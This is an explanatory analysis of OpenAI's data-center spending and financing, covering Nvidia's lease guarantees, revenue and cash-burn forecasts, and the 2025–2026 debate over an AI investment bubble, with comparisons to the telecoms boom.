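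Investors reacted badly to the July reports. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, according to Axios, and the price of insuring its bonds against default rose by the most in one day since active trading in those contracts began the previous November. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so the fall wiped out about $225 billion, almost as much as the guarantee then under discussion. Few investors can have thought Nvidia was almost certain to lose the full guarantee. They were presumably also worried about the $350 billion for chips, and about what it meant for demand that Nvidia's best-known customer needed so much help. The shares were near a record high when the smaller guarantee came in August.

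Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the label. "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," he wrote. Nvidia argues that AI companies have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their credit. It compares securing a site to booking scarce memory chips in advance. Other tenants could use the same equipment if OpenAI left. Most of Nvidia's customers will continue to find their own sites.

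Huang explains who pays if all goes well, which doesn't answer the objection about what happens otherwise. The Ohio deal is circular by the definition above, but that doesn't make it a bad deal for Nvidia. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so one generation of chips for the first phase would bring in $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the cap. This assumes that today's margins last and that someone pays for the chips before any default. The calculation also supports the critics to some extent, because a seller with such margins has good reason to guarantee even a shaky customer.

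Nvidia changed chief executives in November 2026, which raised doubts about its promises, but the terms stayed the same because the contracts bind the company, whoever runs it. Asked on 16 November whether the guarantees still carried the same weight, Altman said that people still trusted them "very much", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman won't say whether Jensen Huang should return to Nvidia*. He cited no market prices to support this, and he needs lenders to believe it. Nvidia's profits are a better reason for confidence. The company earned $59.7 billion in the quarter to July, and two quarters at that rate would more than cover the whole $105 billion. However, a collapse in AI demand that bankrupted OpenAI would cut Nvidia's profits too.

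### Why projected cash burn fell while planned spending rose

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even as its planned compute spending rose to $856 billion. Stan attributes this to partners, who finance much of the construction.

Leasing does delay the cost. In another invented example, a $20 billion data center opens at the start of 2028. If OpenAI bought it, the full $20 billion would count as cash burn before 2030. If OpenAI rented the building for $2 billion a year, it would pay only $6 billion by the end of 2030, but $40 billion over 20 years.

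This can't be the whole explanation if the $856 billion counts only what OpenAI itself will pay. In that case the total already includes the rent, and a higher total would mean OpenAI burns more cash unless revenue rose or other costs fell. OpenAI did raise its forecast of 2030 revenue, from about $200 billion in November 2025 to $350 billion by July 2026.

Revenue on that scale could account for the figures without any hidden money from partners. If it grows at a constant rate from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, it will total about $760 billion over the five years. With another $278 billion from investors, lenders and savings, OpenAI could spend roughly $1.04 trillion, enough to cover the $856 billion for compute and $182 billion of other spending.

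The lower forecast therefore depends heavily on sales that OpenAI has not yet made. If revenue were 20% below this path over the five years, OpenAI would have to find another $152 billion or cut its spending, and it would still owe rent on every data center it had already leased.

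## Whether the spending is reckless or part of a bubble

Altman himself used the word "bubble" three times in 15 seconds at the dinner and joked that it would make headlines, Nolan reports. He compared the AI boom to the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when people "got overexcited" about the internet, which did matter. He said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI too, and that some start-ups with three employees had "insane" valuations, but he also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. "Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money," he said, while a lot of other people would make a phenomenal amount (Fortune 2025, citing The Verge).

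Much of the coverage combined these remarks with Altman's statement about spending trillions, which blurred three separate claims: that AI shares are overpriced, that the industry is building too many data centers, and that OpenAI's own plan is unsound. Shares can be overpriced even if customers use all the data centers' capacity, because investors can overpay for a good business. And OpenAI could go bankrupt if a rival took its customers, even if the industry had built the right number of data centers.

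In August 2025 the claim about share prices had the best evidence. About 2% of the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, made up almost 40% of its value, according to a Bloomberg columnist whom Edwards quotes. But the seven big technology companies that dominate the index had also raised their earnings per share by 26% in a year. Edwards concluded that some shares looked overpriced but that AI was not another tulip mania, because the businesses were real.

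Altman agreed that prices were too high but denied that OpenAI's plan was unsound. He was vaguer about overbuilding, saying in September 2025 that "people will get burned on overinvesting and people also get burned on underinvesting," according to Quartz. *Sam Altman on AI bubble* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes him at OpenAI's Texas site as saying that people make "some dumb capital allocations" from time to time. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, was blunter, telling a podcast that month that AI would transform the economy and that "we're also in a bubble".

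### Whether Altman contradicted himself

PC Gamer's *'Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money'* joked, with some justification, that the losers would "obviously" not include OpenAI investors. EMSNow's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* points out that while Altman was warning about overexcited investors, OpenAI was negotiating a share sale that valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion a few months earlier. The new valuation was about 38 times its yearly revenue.

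Altman's position is awkward but consistent, because a market can be overpriced on average even if one company in it is worth the money.

The more serious criticism is that OpenAI's plan depends on the excitement Altman was warning about. Most of the $278 billion the company expects to burn by 2030 has to come from investors and lenders. If Altman's warning is right, some of that money is available only because they are overexcited. It would stop when they calmed down, and his plan would fail.

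One answer is that a company should raise money while it is cheap. Amazon sold several hundred million dollars of convertible bonds in early 2000, just before the dotcom crash, and the cash helped it survive. But Amazon needed one well-timed sale, and OpenAI needs new money almost every year until 2030. In July 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", according to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026). So his two opinions are consistent, but the plan works only if revenue arrives before investors lose interest.

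### The fall in technology shares in August 2025

On Tuesday 19 August, five days after the dinner, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, its biggest one-day drop in three weeks. *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Nvidia lost 3.5%, AMD 5.4%, Oracle 5.9% and the software company Palantir 9.4%. By the next morning, Brady's newsletter listed "AI bubble fears" as the cause. Technology shares fell again that day, but by less.

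Nusca gives two possible causes for the decline, Altman's remarks and an MIT report that found 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from their investments in generative AI, but adds that it might just be a small correction. The timing makes Altman's remarks a somewhat less likely cause. Axios published them on Friday 15 August, so traders had two sessions to react, and the S&P 500 closed flat near its record on the Monday. The MIT report was more relevant bad news because it concerned the customers whose spending is supposed to pay for the data centers.

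Neither explains everything that fell. Bitcoin dropped 2.7%, and markets in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong also fell. Investors were also waiting for the Federal Reserve chair's speech on interest rates that Friday. Nobody can separate these causes using two days of prices, and a 1.4% fall is too small to need a special explanation. Altman's remarks may have added to the nervousness, but there is very little evidence that they caused the fall.

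### Altman's case for building

Altman's defense of the spending rests on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Altman's first argument, that demand exceeded supply, has held up best. In June 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "in 26 we still won't have enough compute", according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. Among suppliers, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also said that demand exceeded supply. The memory maker Micron had commitments for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments and could not see when supply would catch up, according to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026). Samsung had already sold all of its 2027 output of high-bandwidth memory, which is used in AI chips, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

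But a shortage only shows that people want more at today's price. According to a Tom's Hardware story reposted on SemiWiki, Altman said in 2026 that customers had begun to complain about the cost, an issue he said never came up at the start of the year. He said some joked that they had spent the whole year's budget in the first quarter. Customers who spend a budget that fast clearly find the product useful, but they may not be willing to double the budget next year.

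Altman also gave the example of spending $300 billion on data centers to sell $400 billion of services. He didn't say how long the sales would take, and whether the spending is reckless depends on that. Friar endorsed a rule of thumb that one gigawatt brings in about $10 billion of revenue, presumably per year. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, $300 billion would buy 6 gigawatts, which would bring in $60 billion a year and take almost seven years to reach $400 billion.

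That is slow for this kind of equipment, because chips make up about three-quarters of the cost and technology companies usually write them off over five or six years. Six years of sales would bring in $360 billion, leaving $60 billion above the construction cost to pay for electricity, staff, interest and the training of new models. The plan is plausible, but it leaves a comfortable margin only if each gigawatt earns more than it does now, which it might. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that these two companies can outbid everyone else for computing power because they earn more from it.

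The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would together need about $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for enough computing power, and would fall $800 billion short, Quartz reports. That same week, Altman argued that more compute was the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*. Both claims can be right, because extra compute can raise revenue by less than it costs.

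The premise about profit is the weakest. "We're profitable on inference," Altman said at the dinner, according to Axios, and without training "we'd be a very profitable company". He added that OpenAI would always be training the next model. A company that stopped would soon be selling an old model against newer ones, so training is a running cost. OpenAI's total spending in 2025 was more than twice its revenue, so any profit on inference fell far short of covering its other costs.

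Altman later answered that inference will outgrow training. In his July 2026 interview, he said that a modest profit on "trillions of dollars" of revenue would pay for training, as 龙 reports. In October he told Samsung executives that OpenAI could win by selling at low margins and enormous volume from the cheapest infrastructure in the industry. But low margins would make training harder to fund. At a 10% margin, OpenAI's target of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 would leave $35 billion for training, about what the whole company spent in 2025. Training also may not shrink as a share of the total. Patel discusses a shift of computing power back from inference to training as AI gets better at helping to build its successors.

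Finally, OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than Altman's critics expected. In November 2025, Altman said revenue was "well more" than $13 billion a year and hinted at $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). OpenAI expects its revenue to grow by about 180% in 2026, and one more year at that pace would bring it to $100 billion. In July, Altman said revenue across the industry had risen faster than anyone expected. OpenAI had been so worried about having too many chips that it started several side businesses partly to use them.

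To reach its 2030 target from there, OpenAI needs to grow by about 77% a year for four years. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* gives a reason for doubt, which is that people may use vastly more AI while the price of each unit collapses. The blog's example is Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. The blog expects Illumina's revenue to be flat between 2021 and 2026, despite the hope that cheaper sequencing would bring in more business. Altman's favorite statistic shows that usage can grow much faster than spending. He told Samsung that the heaviest user in early 2020 consumed about 100,000 tokens a month (a token is a fragment of a word), and the heaviest in early 2026 about 100 billion. That is a millionfold increase in usage, far more than any user's bill can have risen.

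### What economists said

Most of the prominent economists who have commented on AI investment were discussing share prices or the wider economy, and were not answering Altman.

Torsten Slok of Apollo argued in July 2025 that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the leaders of the dotcom boom were at their peak. According to Semafor, he also worried that data centers accounted for too much of American growth. In September, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the economy but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. His figure shows how exposed the economy was to a slowdown in spending, but not whether the data centers were good investments.

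Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has given the most direct reason to think the industry is building too much. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. If that is right, customers will not gain enough to pay for trillions of dollars of equipment. But he based the estimate on what AI could do in 2023 and early 2024, when it could not yet do a day's programming by itself, so it now looks low.

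In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown and that AI companies' share prices looked especially stretched. The same month, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dotcom years. He thought a crash would hurt shareholders without dragging down the banks, because companies were paying for most of the investment with their own cash. That was a fair description of Microsoft and Google, but it fits OpenAI's partners much less well, and borrowing has grown a great deal since.

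Most of those who defended the spending in August 2025 worked in investment. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners advised clients to stay fully invested. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush responded to Altman's remarks by telling Nolan that this was "a 1996 moment", not 1999, and that the boom had years left to run. Ives's comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because investors who bought technology shares in 1996 and held them still went through the dot-com crash.

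The investor Ray Dalio, speaking months before the dinner, came closest to Altman's position. He said the technology would certainly succeed, but that some people were "confusing that with the investments being successful".

### The comparison with the telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable across the country. Many people repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Several companies built parallel networks for the same customers. Prices collapsed, and in 2002 Global Crossing went bankrupt, followed by WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to that time. Most of the new fiber lay unused for years.

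The shareholders and many of the lenders lost their money, but the cable was still in the ground. Fiber lasts for decades, and companies can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. New owners bought it cheaply and used it to carry internet traffic in the following years.

AI data centers would leave less behind. The land, buildings and power connections would remain useful, but they are only about a quarter of the cost. Investors in 2002 could at least hope that demand would eventually catch up with the fiber, but a chip that sits idle for five years is worth very little, because Nvidia brings out a better one nearly every year.

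The comparison also favors Altman in one respect. Telecoms companies built networks for traffic that didn't yet exist, whereas AI companies are using their chips as soon as they can get them. While computing power is scarce, customers will rent even older chips. The danger is a pause in demand, which chips, unlike fiber, could not outlast.

### Altman's 2026 warnings and the fall in AI shares

By late 2026 Altman was saying openly that parts of the industry were building too much. On 31 October he met about 50 Samsung executives near Seoul and told them that demand had been double counted. He said only OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, were really driving large increases, so a supply shock and an unstable period could follow. He also forecast enormous long-term growth and asked for more investment in the supply chain. *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발"* (박 and 임, 2026) describes a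 record of the questions and answers that a Korean newspaper obtained.

Altman explained the double counting on 16 November. Many companies now make AI chips, and many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, who will not need all of it. For example, if OpenAI wants 10 gigawatts of chips and three suppliers each expect to provide 6, the suppliers will prepare for 18 gigawatts in total, and 8 will have no buyer. Constantin reports that Altman insisted the data center build-out itself was solid.

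OpenAI helped cause this by making deals and plans with four chip suppliers. If buyers don't need everything every supplier offers, some of the 34 gigawatts in those deals may never be built, which would weaken the best evidence for "trillions."

He was harsher about neoclouds, the newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips. According to *Altman：算力需求再旺，也撑不起这样的疯狂扩张*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, he said some were planning huge amounts of capacity without enough revenue or buyers, and that the whole industry could suffer if this caused economic trouble. He exempted OpenAI, saying there was real demand for what it was building. He has an interest in making this distinction, because neoclouds compete with OpenAI for chips, power and lenders, but investors reached much the same view of neoclouds in October.

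Shares in Oracle and the neoclouds fell on 14 October over worries about CoreWeave's debt (Deutscher, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*, 2026). Shares in CoreWeave and two competitors, Nebius and IREN, fell 15% to 20% in one week that month, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% (Parekh, *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, 2026). At that rate, each new billion dollars of debt would cost about $150 million a year in interest. *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026), from the Japanese site クラウド Watch, noted that investors were selling although demand for chips was strong, and cited a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds would struggle to stay independent.

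Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in a month by 17 November, Duprey reports. Its sales showed no sign of a slump, at $96 billion in the quarter to July and an expected $108 billion or so in the next. The fall may be due partly to Jensen Huang's departure and partly to Nvidia's exposure to weak customers. Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centers, including the one for OpenAI in Ohio. It expects AI labs that it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year.

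By mid-November, suppliers were reporting that chips were in use and orders were rising, the opposite of what a shortage of customers would have caused. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, said that customers had booked nearly all of its 2027 output and were ordering for 2028. Investors were also still willing to buy AI shares, and Anthropic went public that same week. But they had become much more reluctant to lend to companies like CoreWeave, which lost $709 million in a quarter. That reluctance could hurt OpenAI even if it keeps its own customers, because its partners borrow to build data centers.
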